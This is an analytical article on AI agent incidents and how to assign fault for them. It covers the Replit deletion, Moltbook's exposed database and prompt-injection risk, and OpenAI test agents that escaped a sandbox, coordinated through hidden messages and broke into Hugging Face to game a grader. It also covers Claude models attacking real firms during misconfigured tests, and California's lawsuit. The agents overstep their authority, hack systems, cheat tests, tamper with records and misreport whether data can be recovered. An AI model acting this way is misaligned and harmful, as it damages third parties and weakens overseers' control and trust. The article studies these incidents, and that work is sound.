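Amazon's cloud business also blamed human error after its coding agent Kiro deleted a live system in December 2025 to rebuild it. This caused a 13-hour outage, according to the Australian Computer Society. The society also cites an Anthropic study in which about 20% of new Claude Code users let the agent act without asking for approval, rising to over 40% as they gained experience. Any safety plan that depends on people checking an agent's work therefore has to allow for them checking less over time.

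### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, said publicly that he "didn't write a single line of code" for the site. He vibe-coded it, describing what he wanted and letting AI write the program. In late January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site like ordinary visitors and within minutes found a way into the whole database, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*.

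Moltbook used a hosted database service called Supabase. The code that the site sent to every visitor's browser included a key to the database. This is normal with Supabase, and it is safe as long as the site has set up row-level security, a feature that uses rules to limit which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone who found the key could get everyone's records and had roughly the powers of an administrator.

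Wiz found that outsiders could read:

- login tokens for 1.5 million agents, each of which was enough to take over that agent's account
- about 35,000 email addresses
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys for OpenAI and other services.

Outsiders could also edit any post on the site. This was arguably worse than the leak, because an attacker could have put prompt injections in posts that thousands of agents read. Jameson O'Reilly, a hacker who independently discovered the open database, described a subtler version to Gizmodo, in which an attacker with an agent's token could add instructions to that agent's past posts. The agent might later follow them because it trusted its own history.

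The 1.5 million tokens belonged to about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each, so the number of people at risk was much smaller than the number of tokens. Wiz found nothing to stop one person from registering millions of agents.

Moltbook responded quickly once it knew. Wiz's timeline, in UTC, runs from Saturday evening into Sunday:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook |
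| 22:06 | Wiz reports the missing rules |
| 23:29 | Moltbook closes the tables of agents and owners |
| 00:13 | It closes the private messages |
| 00:31 | Wiz discovers that outsiders can still edit posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks the editing |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, one with 29,631 email addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook closes the last of them |

Moltbook's last repair came 2 hours and 54 minutes after the report, while Microsoft needed months to fix EchoLeak, a far harder problem. Moltbook still needed several rounds of repairs because each one covered only the tables that someone had already noticed.

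Even after the database was closed, anyone who had copied an exposed token could keep using it until Moltbook replaced it. O'Reilly told Gizmodo that replacing all the tokens would lock the agents out, and that Moltbook might have no other way to send their owners new ones. Schlicht had stopped answering O'Reilly, so O'Reilly assumed that the old tokens still worked. It is not publicly known how long the database had been open before Wiz found it, or whether anyone else had copied it.

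Meta bought Moltbook in March, the same month as its own incident, The News International's *Meta AI breach* reports.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software for its customers. Jason Lemkin was using it for SaaStr, a professional network. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program, and had told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it. On 18 July 2025 he posted that the agent had deleted the entire database. Dhaka Stream reports that the database held data on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

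The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it by hand, according to Fortune (2025). Another customer might have believed the agent and given up, which would have made a recoverable loss permanent. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", a line that many news reports repeated. A model's explanation of its own mistake is more generated text and weak evidence of what went wrong.

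Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". Replit began to separate each customer's development database, which the agent uses for testing, from the production database, which real users depend on. It also improved its tools for restoring data and developed a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes are better than a more strongly worded instruction because they don't depend on the model obeying it.

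### Intent, care and authority

Nobody is known to have intended harm in any of the three cases, but they differ in care and authority:

| Case | Did those responsible take reasonable care? | Did the agent exceed its authority? | Labels that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Unclear | Yes, by posting | Misaligned action; accidental or negligent |
| Moltbook | No | No sign of it | Negligent |
| Replit | Probably not | Yes | Misaligned action, negligent |

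Moltbook is the easiest case to judge, because its founder launched a site that held strangers' credentials without a standard protection, and the researchers noticed within minutes. Wiz judges it less harshly, describing repeated rounds of repair as common in new platforms. That is a fair excuse for unsolved problems, such as proving that an "agent" isn't a person with a script, but a poor one for leaving out a precaution that the database service already offered. If a criminal copied the tokens before Wiz found them, an attacker was involved too, and only Moltbook or Supabase could have the records to show it.

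Replit's agent directly violated its instructions, but Replit was also at fault for giving an agent that makes mistakes access to live data while the agent was still developing the program. Software companies have long kept development separate from live data because human programmers also delete things by mistake. If other customers turn out to have reported similar deletions before July 2025, the "probably not" in the table would become "no".

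The Meta case is the hardest because the unauthorised action wasn't the harmful one. The agent exceeded its authority by posting without approval, assuming that nobody had set it up to post automatically. The harm came from its wrong advice, which was within its authority because the engineer had asked for advice. In that respect, the agent resembles the assistant that picked the wrong Mr Martin. According to The Verge, it isn't clear whether the engineer had meant to post the answer anyway.

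Whether Meta was careful depends on the unspecified issues in its internal report. If Meta had a sensible review in place and it failed because of an unrelated fault, the incident was an accident. If one employee could expose user data by following a forum post, Meta was negligent, because it should expect its staff to make mistakes. A later incident makes negligence a little more likely. In June, Meta paused an AI training project after data about its employees became visible throughout the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026).

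### Does protection against attackers cover accidents?

Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* that securing an agent against attackers also protects against accidents. They studied 12 open-source agents that test systems for weaknesses by attacking them. In 10 of the 12, someone who controlled the system under test could attack back and reach the computer of the person running the agent.

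The researchers propose a design that assumes the worst about the model. The model's tools run in a separate, disposable environment that contains no secrets, and a proxy outside this environment decides which addresses it may contact. The researchers argue that a system that limits the damage from deliberate manipulation is "by construction" also robust against failures that arise on their own, such as a hallucination or a planning error. They cite news coverage of the Replit deletion as an example.

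This reasoning holds for limits on what an agent can reach. Suppose a designer ensures that no series of actions available to an agent can cost more than $1,000. An attacker would look for the most expensive series, while a confused agent might take any of them by accident, but both are limited to the same actions and so can't exceed that amount. If Replit's agent had been unable to reach the production database, neither an attacker nor a planning error could have made it delete the data. Likewise, Yue's emails would have been safe if her agent hadn't had permission to delete them.

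Capping the loss per success in the expected-loss formula limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. A defence that only lowers an attack's chance of success may do nothing about accidents. For example, a filter that catches 99% of malicious emails doesn't help when an assistant sends a payroll file to the wrong client. A low attack success rate in a competition like Gray Swan's is therefore weak evidence that an agent will rarely make a damaging mistake when nobody is attacking it.

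The argument also depends on whether damage includes harm to the system under test. In Pasquini and colleagues' model, that system belongs to the attacker, and the aim is to protect the person who runs the agent. The proxy can keep the agent away from everyone else's systems, but it has to let the agent reach the one it is testing. If a hospital has paid for a test of its own system, the agent could crash that system by mistake even when the design works as intended.

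Sandboxing leaves a bigger gap when a person carries out an agent's advice. Clayton said that Meta's agent ran in a secure development environment and took no technical action. Even a perfect sandbox would have let the agent's answer through, because the agent was there to answer questions. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, made the same point in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, saying that the agent didn't need privileged access and "just needed a human to trust its output".

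Pasquini and colleagues deliberately leave this out because, they write, none of the tools they studied hands decisions to a person, so their model makes no assumptions about how people behave. They do warn that an operator might run a malicious file the agent has produced, and they suggest inspecting files or requiring human approval before accepting them. Inspection works less well on unintentional mistakes. A reviewer can look for hidden code, but can't tell that a recommended setting is wrong without already knowing the right one.

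The argument holds if the system includes the employees and the company's access controls. If Meta could withstand a malicious colleague who talks an engineer into opening user data, it could also withstand an agent that gives the same advice by mistake. The protection then has to apply where the change in access takes effect, for instance through a rule that two people must approve it. Securing only the agent, even with a very good sandbox, doesn't protect a company against this kind of accident.

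### How hacking ability could make the same mistakes costlier

None of these failures required advanced hacking ability, and a model with far less cyber capability than Mythos Preview could have filled the AI's role in all three. Meta's agent wrote a wrong answer, Moltbook lacked a basic protection, and Replit's agent used access it already had.

A mistake like Moltbook's becomes more expensive when attackers can search for openings cheaply. Suppose that someone with bad intentions checks a given site at random moments, on average once every T days, and that the site has a hole for t days. Then:

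chance that an attacker finds the hole = 1 − e^(−t / T)

For a hole that stays open for three days, with invented values of T:

| Average time between checks | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 10% |
| 7 days | 35% |
| 1 day | 95% |

The developer has made the same mistake in each row. A whole attempted break-in cost about $4 in the Cairn campaign, which suggests that attackers can already afford to check a promising site every day. An attacker who got in could also hijack agents by planting posts, and a more capable model would make each hijacked agent more dangerous to its owner.

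Defenders can use the same ability to find a security hole first. Wiz, which sells cloud security, suggests that AI coding assistants could turn on row-level security by default and that hosting services could scan for exposed credentials. Either measure would probably have protected Moltbook's users if the founder had left it on.

At Meta, the exposure ended when the company removed the extra access. Although there is no sign that this happened, a capable agent working for one of the unauthorised engineers might have found a password in the exposed data and used it to enter another system. Meta would then have had a second breach to find after closing the first.

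Replit's fix relies on a barrier between the agent and the live data, which an agent that can exploit vulnerabilities may get around. Agents already take drastic steps with the tools they have. ACS describes an experiment by Northeastern University researchers in which an agent had no way to delete an individual email, so it reset the whole email program and destroyed the team's messages. In August 2026, Meta reported a more serious case, in which a mistake by its testing partner gave a model internet access and the model hacked an outside organisation (Moon, 2026, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*).

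## How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Like the Replit deletion, this was a misaligned action, but it took real hacking skill, which the failures at Replit, Meta and Moltbook did not.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dates from 16 July, before the company knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out the same day and describes what the three found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

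### A hacking test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. In each task, an agent has to use a specified vulnerability in a target program to retrieve a flag. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

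Many of the tasks had no legitimate solution, because the specified vulnerability couldn't lead to a working exploit. OpenAI found that no model had given a correct answer to 198 of the tasks, or 22%. The benchmark's makers estimated that roughly 30% to 40% were impossible, according to Wijk and colleagues. Both figures could be right if models had answered some impossible tasks by cheating. Of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

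The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran inside its research network. The store did not isolate agents from each other, so one agent could leave a note where others would find it. The store could also fetch files from outside the network, which gave the agents an indirect route to the internet if they could misuse it.

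### Two months of warnings

The trouble began on 8 May during ordinary training, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it couldn't open without internet access. It tried to break into the package store to get online, and failed. On 12 May another agent, which needed a missing protein database, left a note in the store asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed part of this around the same time.

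On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to the store through a previously unknown vulnerability. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the store to exchange messages, but decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. Staff then discovered the administrator access, took the store offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and a few minutes after midnight agents were on the internet again.

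Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and that the leaders in charge of incidents had not understood how significant the agents' messages were.

OpenAI looks at least partly negligent. It could hardly have predicted each zero-day, but by 5 July it knew that agents in this test had taken over the system that separated them from the internet. Two days later, it restarted the tests with the same kind of shared system.

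### From a message board to 41 production workers

The rebuilt store had new restrictions, but the agents soon found another way to leave messages in it. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided the work, and one agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others.

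The agents turned to Hugging Face because they thought it might hold material about their tests. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and shared them. Early on 11 July, agents uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's software reveal some of its secrets. About 12 hours later, they were running their own commands on a worker, one of the units that process uploaded datasets. They then ran code on 41 production workers, and in under 13 hours they went from access to one worker to administrator-level access in several parts of the network. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

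A model with the same inclination to cheat but less skill at hacking would probably have stayed inside the sandbox, because getting out required exploiting vulnerabilities that the store's maker didn't know about. The exposed credentials were a more familiar kind of carelessness, which any attacker could have exploited.

The known harm to customers is small for such a deep intrusion. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. It still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials across its systems.

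### Discovery on both sides

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, using a language model that sorts security alerts. The company then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. The safeguards therefore hindered Hugging Face in responding to agents that OpenAI was running with its own filters turned off.

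OpenAI found out about the breach because the agents had also attacked its own systems. On 19 July an alert led staff to agents that had broken further into the company's research systems. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in there. OpenAI shut down ExploitGym, and on 25 July it stopped all use and training of the research model. It claims the monitoring it has since added would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

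The published accounts give different dates for the incident, mostly because they date different events:

| Event | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| An agent first uses an exposed Hugging Face credential | 13 May |
| Agents first reach the internet through the package store | 26 May |
| Agents reach it again after the rebuild | 8 July |
| Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July |
| Hugging Face cuts them off | 13 July |
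| Hugging Face announces the intrusion | 16 July |
| OpenAI receives the alert | 19 July |
| OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion | 20 July |
| OpenAI announces the link | 21 July |

OpenAI has found no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July attack, so the best date for the break-in is 11 to 13 July. This was a Saturday to Monday, which fits Hugging Face's description of an attack "over a weekend".

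OpenAI first blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model, in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It later described the second model as a research prototype that it never planned to release. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI also said that Astra was not involved and that incidents at AISI and the testing company Irregular were separate.

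### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym would mark their work. Fortune (2026) had instead reported in July that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August account is similar to Fortune's.

By then the agents could already generate the flag for any task, having worked out how within hours of setting up their message board. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a marker would check how they had obtained the flag and reject a shortcut. They hoped that records on Hugging Face would show them how the marking worked, so they could fool it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags, without attacking anyone.

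The evidence for this motive comes from the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked. The investigators had a model sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour:

| Motive | Any interest | Main motive |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding or reaching the marking system | 97 | about 60 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' runs | 89 | about 30 |

Most agents showed both interests, so the two explanations overlap. The investigators didn't have time to check the sorting carefully. Their analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. Some agents had also tampered with the records of their own actions, although the investigators found only small-scale tests. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report.

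Even so, the agents' messages, reasoning and choice of files are all good evidence that they were trying to pass a test. Reasoning written before an action is also better evidence than the "panicked" explanation that Replit's agent gave afterwards. The evidence for the split between 60 and 30 is much weaker.

Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But many agents recognised that they were exceeding their authority. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Of the 533 agents already on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. At least one declined because it considered the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases of an agent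 considering whether to alert a person, and none of them alerted anyone.

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library by studying its outputs. Instead, it found a way to reach the original and copied it. The training process rewarded the agent for the match, which made similar shortcuts more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating increased during the training runs that led to the research model.

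### What carries over to products

The break-in is poor evidence of how often ChatGPT would attack a company while helping a customer. The test agents lacked the filters, standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that running it with a product's wrapper and system prompt could cut the rate more than 100-fold. Automatic review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

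These are preliminary results from a company with an obvious interest in them. OpenAI refers to ChatGPT's wrapper in one passage and to Codex's in another. It also reports the size of the drop but not the underlying rates. If 10% of test agents attacked infrastructure, a 100-fold drop would leave 0.1%, and a million equally difficult tasks would still produce 1,000 attacks. Most customers' tasks are much less likely to provoke an attack, so the real rate should be far lower, but we can't calculate it from the ratio alone.

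An ordinary agent also starts with access that the test agents had to steal. Suppose Omar asks his company's agent to download last year's invoices from a supplier's website, but the supplier has closed his account. The agent already has internet access, so it doesn't need to escape from anything. If it is very persistent, it might look for somebody else's password instead of reporting the problem, as a sensible agent would.

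OpenAI's agents did something similar in May, when one used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for the missing protein database it needed. That agent was in a training run, not a product, but its task had nothing to do with hacking, so this small episode may be more relevant to operators than the July attack.

The damage can be more personal when an agent reaches people's records. In June 2026 agents accessed files related to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and in another incident agents publicly posted 53 user images. Both incidents involved real people's data, but that isn't enough to classify either as a failure of a product in use. A research agent can reach real files if it gets onto the internet, and a developer may handle users' images in training or testing as well as in a product. To classify each incident, an investigator would need to know whether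 a customer or a research job had started the agent and which safeguards were on, though the problem is the same for the people whose data was exposed.

Operators can take some precautions without knowing how often agents misbehave. They can limit an agent's credentials, check whether shared services let it bypass network limits, and give it an acceptable way to fail. Some of the agents that considered reporting the Hugging Face attack wrote that they had no one to notify. They didn't search for a way to report it, so a reporting button might not have helped, but adding one would take little work.

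### Tests of unrequested attacks

AISI has also measured how often agents attack or break rules without being asked. In July 2026 it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of cyber tests. These occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of affected runs is about 4% to 14%.

In September, AISI reported on a test of whether an agent would carry out a supply-chain attack on targets outside its task. The test was fully simulated, so no real organisation was at risk. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed the unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's hacking filters were off for Astra, as in the Zero Energy test, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often customers would see this behaviour.

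The 8% from July and the 29% from September also aren't directly comparable, because the July figure counts runs with any unsanctioned action and the September figure counts only completed attacks. The comparison between Astra and Sol is more useful, but it combines two different properties of a model.

### Ability and tendency

An agent completes an unrequested attack only if it tries to attack and is good enough to succeed:

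chance of a completed attack = chance that the agent tries × chance that an attempt succeeds

The first factor is the model's tendency to attack and the second is its ability. Invented numbers show how different models could produce results close to AISI's:

| Model | Tries | Succeeds when it tries | Completes the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Newer model, equally inclined to attack | 60% | 49% | 29% |
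| Newer model, half as inclined to attack | 30% | 97% | 29% |

In the last row, the newer model is better behaved than the older one but completes almost five times as many attacks. Greater ability probably explains at least part of the real gap, since Astra solved AISI's hardest range and Sol never did. To find out how much, testers need to count attempts as well as successes.

Ability and tendency also need different test conditions. To measure ability, testers remove the safeguards, allow plenty of tokens and ask the model to attack. To measure tendency, they need to give the model ordinary jobs, including some it can't complete honestly, with the instructions, credentials and safeguards it would have in use. As OpenAI's 100-fold drop shows, a different system prompt and wrapper can change what a model tries without removing its hacking skill.

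ExploitGym was designed to measure models' abilities, and OpenAI learned about its models' tendencies by accident. The cheating could also have inflated the scores, as cheating could have in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

We still don't know how far the agents would have gone. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether an agent would have done something worse under different circumstances. The investigation at OpenAI did not cover that question. An agent that steals code to pass a test might or might not be willing to delete a hospital's records for the same purpose, and we can't tell which from its score on a hacking benchmark.

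An agent that keeps attempting unrequested attacks at the same rate becomes more dangerous as its hacking ability grows. If it attempts an attack in 1% of its tasks and succeeds 5% of the time, it carries out a successful attack in one of every 2,000 tasks. If its success rate rises to 80%, it does so in one of every 125. To keep the risk at its old level, the developer would have to make the agent 16 times less likely to try.

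## Misconfigured tests, California's suit against OpenAI and the question of fault

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests for similar incidents. It eventually found four tests in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown vulnerability to get online, whereas the machines in Anthropic's tests were already connected to the internet.

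In such a case, people make the first mistake and a model does the hacking, so it is hard to say who or what was at fault. California's attorney general raised a version of that question in court in November, when he sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

### Tests with an open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents. In each, Claude was working on a capture-the-flag task in an environment built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The machines were actually connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

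| Model | What led it to a real company | What it did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional target shared its name with a real website | Attacked the real company in four runs | Stolen credentials and user data, deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The exercise mentioned a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name | Package ran on 15 systems, and the model entered a security company's database |
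| Internal research model | Its target machine shut down after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company | Downloaded files, a remote-control script left behind |

Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, then found the real company of the same name online. In all four runs, it wrote at some point that the system was real but continued. Anthropic considers this incident's effects the most serious of the three.

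Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's staff to install a package that was not on the real PyPI registry. It published a malicious package under that name for the company to install. Publishing it took more than 1,300 actions, including a failed search for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package after about an hour.

Anthropic concluded in September that all 15 systems probably belonged to security vendors, which install new packages to check whether they are malicious. But one vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the vendor's database.

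The fourth incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic missed it in its first search. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Meta's August case also began with a testing partner's mistake. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported such incidents months after they happened.

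By 30 July Anthropic had made contact with two of the first three organisations. Neither had noticed the break-in, and they might never have found out without Anthropic's search.

### With a less capable model

The break-ins took little skill. Claude got in through weak passwords, pages without a login and SQL injection, methods a student could learn in a few weeks. A weaker model might therefore have done much the same damage in the Opus 4.7 test, where the real company was easy to find and poorly defended.

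In the other tests, persistence mattered more. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Mythos 5 hit one obstacle after another before it could publish anything. A model with a 0.1% chance of getting stuck for good at each action has about a 25% chance of lasting 1,400 actions. If the chance of getting stuck is 1%, the chance of lasting that long is less than one in a million. A model from early 2025, when Anthropic began running these tests, would most likely have failed to reach its target, tried a few alternatives and given up. The open connection would then have done no harm, and probably nobody would have noticed it.

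A company can test carelessly for a year without trouble, then have a serious incident when it runs the same tests on a more capable model. The year without incidents would be due as much to the old model's limits as to the company's precautions.

### California's claims

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The complaint is 31 pages long, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the complaint's two claims.

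The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing could harm businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this potential harm outweighs the social value of the tests.

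Neither claim is for negligence, the usual basis for suing someone over carelessness. Florida did include negligence in its June suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, PPC Land (2026) reports. But Bonta's main allegation would fit a negligence case well. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

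OpenAI's own timeline supports much of this, since the tests resumed only days after staff discovered that agents had taken over the package store. But hardly anyone could have guessed that the agents would choose Hugging Face, whose chief executive told CBS News that the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented". Courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the victim or the exact route. "Entirely" goes too far, but by 7 July it was foreseeable that agents in these tests would get out again and misuse someone else's systems.

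Bonta describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents. International Business Times UK reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been as minor as an agent leaving a note in the wrong place.

The claim about misleading statements may be easier to test, because a court can compare what OpenAI told the public with what its staff knew at the time. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive and cites its disclosure that some of its agents had interfered with monitoring.

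The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. It also wants OpenAI to return money or property it gained unfairly, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The suit names OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and allows for 100 more that the state has yet to identify.

The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of the 80 losses of control counted once, the two named defendants would owe $200,000 each, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If each person who relied on a misleading statement counted, a million such people would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion per defendant. In either case, the court order could matter more than the money, since it could determine how OpenAI runs its tests.

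OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. He also said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support that claim, but TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too.

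In the days after the filing, the case was still at the stage of allegations, and no court had ruled on either claim.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

Following industry practice is not a complete defence in negligence law. In 1932 the American judge Learned Hand held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm, even though most tugs did not yet carry the radios that would have warned their crews. He reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

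Anyone who sues for negligence has to prove four things. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, they would be:

1. Duty: OpenAI had to take reasonable care not to harm outsiders such as Hugging Face.
2. Breach: OpenAI took less care than that.
3. Causation: proper care would have prevented the break-in, which was a foreseeable kind of result.
4. Harm: Hugging Face suffered a loss that the law compensates.

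The fourth could be surprisingly difficult. Courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases when nobody is injured and no property is damaged, and Hugging Face's main known cost was rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. California avoids this problem because it isn't suing for one victim's losses.

To decide whether there was a breach, a court has to judge how much care was reasonable. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, Hand suggested comparing three quantities. A precaution is due if:

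B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. The right-hand side is the expected loss. Judges and juries rarely calculate it because they seldom have the numbers, but the formula shows why conduct that counts as careful one year can be negligent the next.

A hypothetical company tests models for hacking ability. There is a 10% chance each year that someone accidentally leaves a test machine online. If a model then breaks into a real company, the loss is $5 million. A thorough check of all connections costs $50,000 a year and, for simplicity, always works.

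| Model | Chance of a break-in if the machine is online | P per year | P × L | Is the check due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5% | 0.05% | $2,500 | No |
| Better | 5% | 0.5% | $25,000 | No |
| Strong | 40% | 4% | $200,000 | Yes |

The check becomes required once a model has more than a 10% chance of breaking in, even though the staff are no more careless than before and the check costs the same.

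If the check caught only 80% of open connections, it would prevent $160,000 of expected loss and still be worth its price. Adding a night guard for $60,000 would not be worthwhile, because the guard could prevent only the remaining $40,000 of expected loss. The formula therefore doesn't require every conceivable precaution, even for a dangerous model.

A company that runs hacking tests can't know the probability P beforehand, because it runs the tests to find out how capable a model is. Anthropic makes this point and concludes that test environments need the same security as any other system its models run in. A careful tester would assume that a new model is at least as capable as the best one so far, and probably more capable.

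A reasonable company's estimate of P also rises each time a similar incident becomes public. After the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two cases in nine days do not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk is "no longer hypothetical". A developer that leaves a hacking test connected to the internet in 2027 will find it much harder to claim that it could not have foreseen an incident.

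In Anthropic's case, the obvious precaution was to try loading an outside web page from a test machine, which takes minutes, although checking every indirect route takes longer. Anthropic concedes that careful checks of the connections beforehand and live monitoring could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. In the terms used here, the failure was probably negligent, with the blame divided between Anthropic and Irregular according to who had agreed to check what. That division isn't public. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is sensible but doesn't establish who was at fault.

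### Other ways to sort failures

Asking about intent, care and authority helps assign responsibility. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, serves a different purpose. It sets out how the company will decide which incidents to make public.

OpenAI defines misalignment as behaviour that isn't consistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Any employee can flag a case. Safety staff then put it in one of three tracks:

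| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | No fixed date |

These tracks sort cases by how much work remains before OpenAI can publish them, so a case's track indicates little about how serious it is or who was at fault. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face would have gone into the slowest track. The delay is understandable because complex cases take time and outsiders may need warning first, but OpenAI has set no deadline for the incidents people outside the company most need to hear about.

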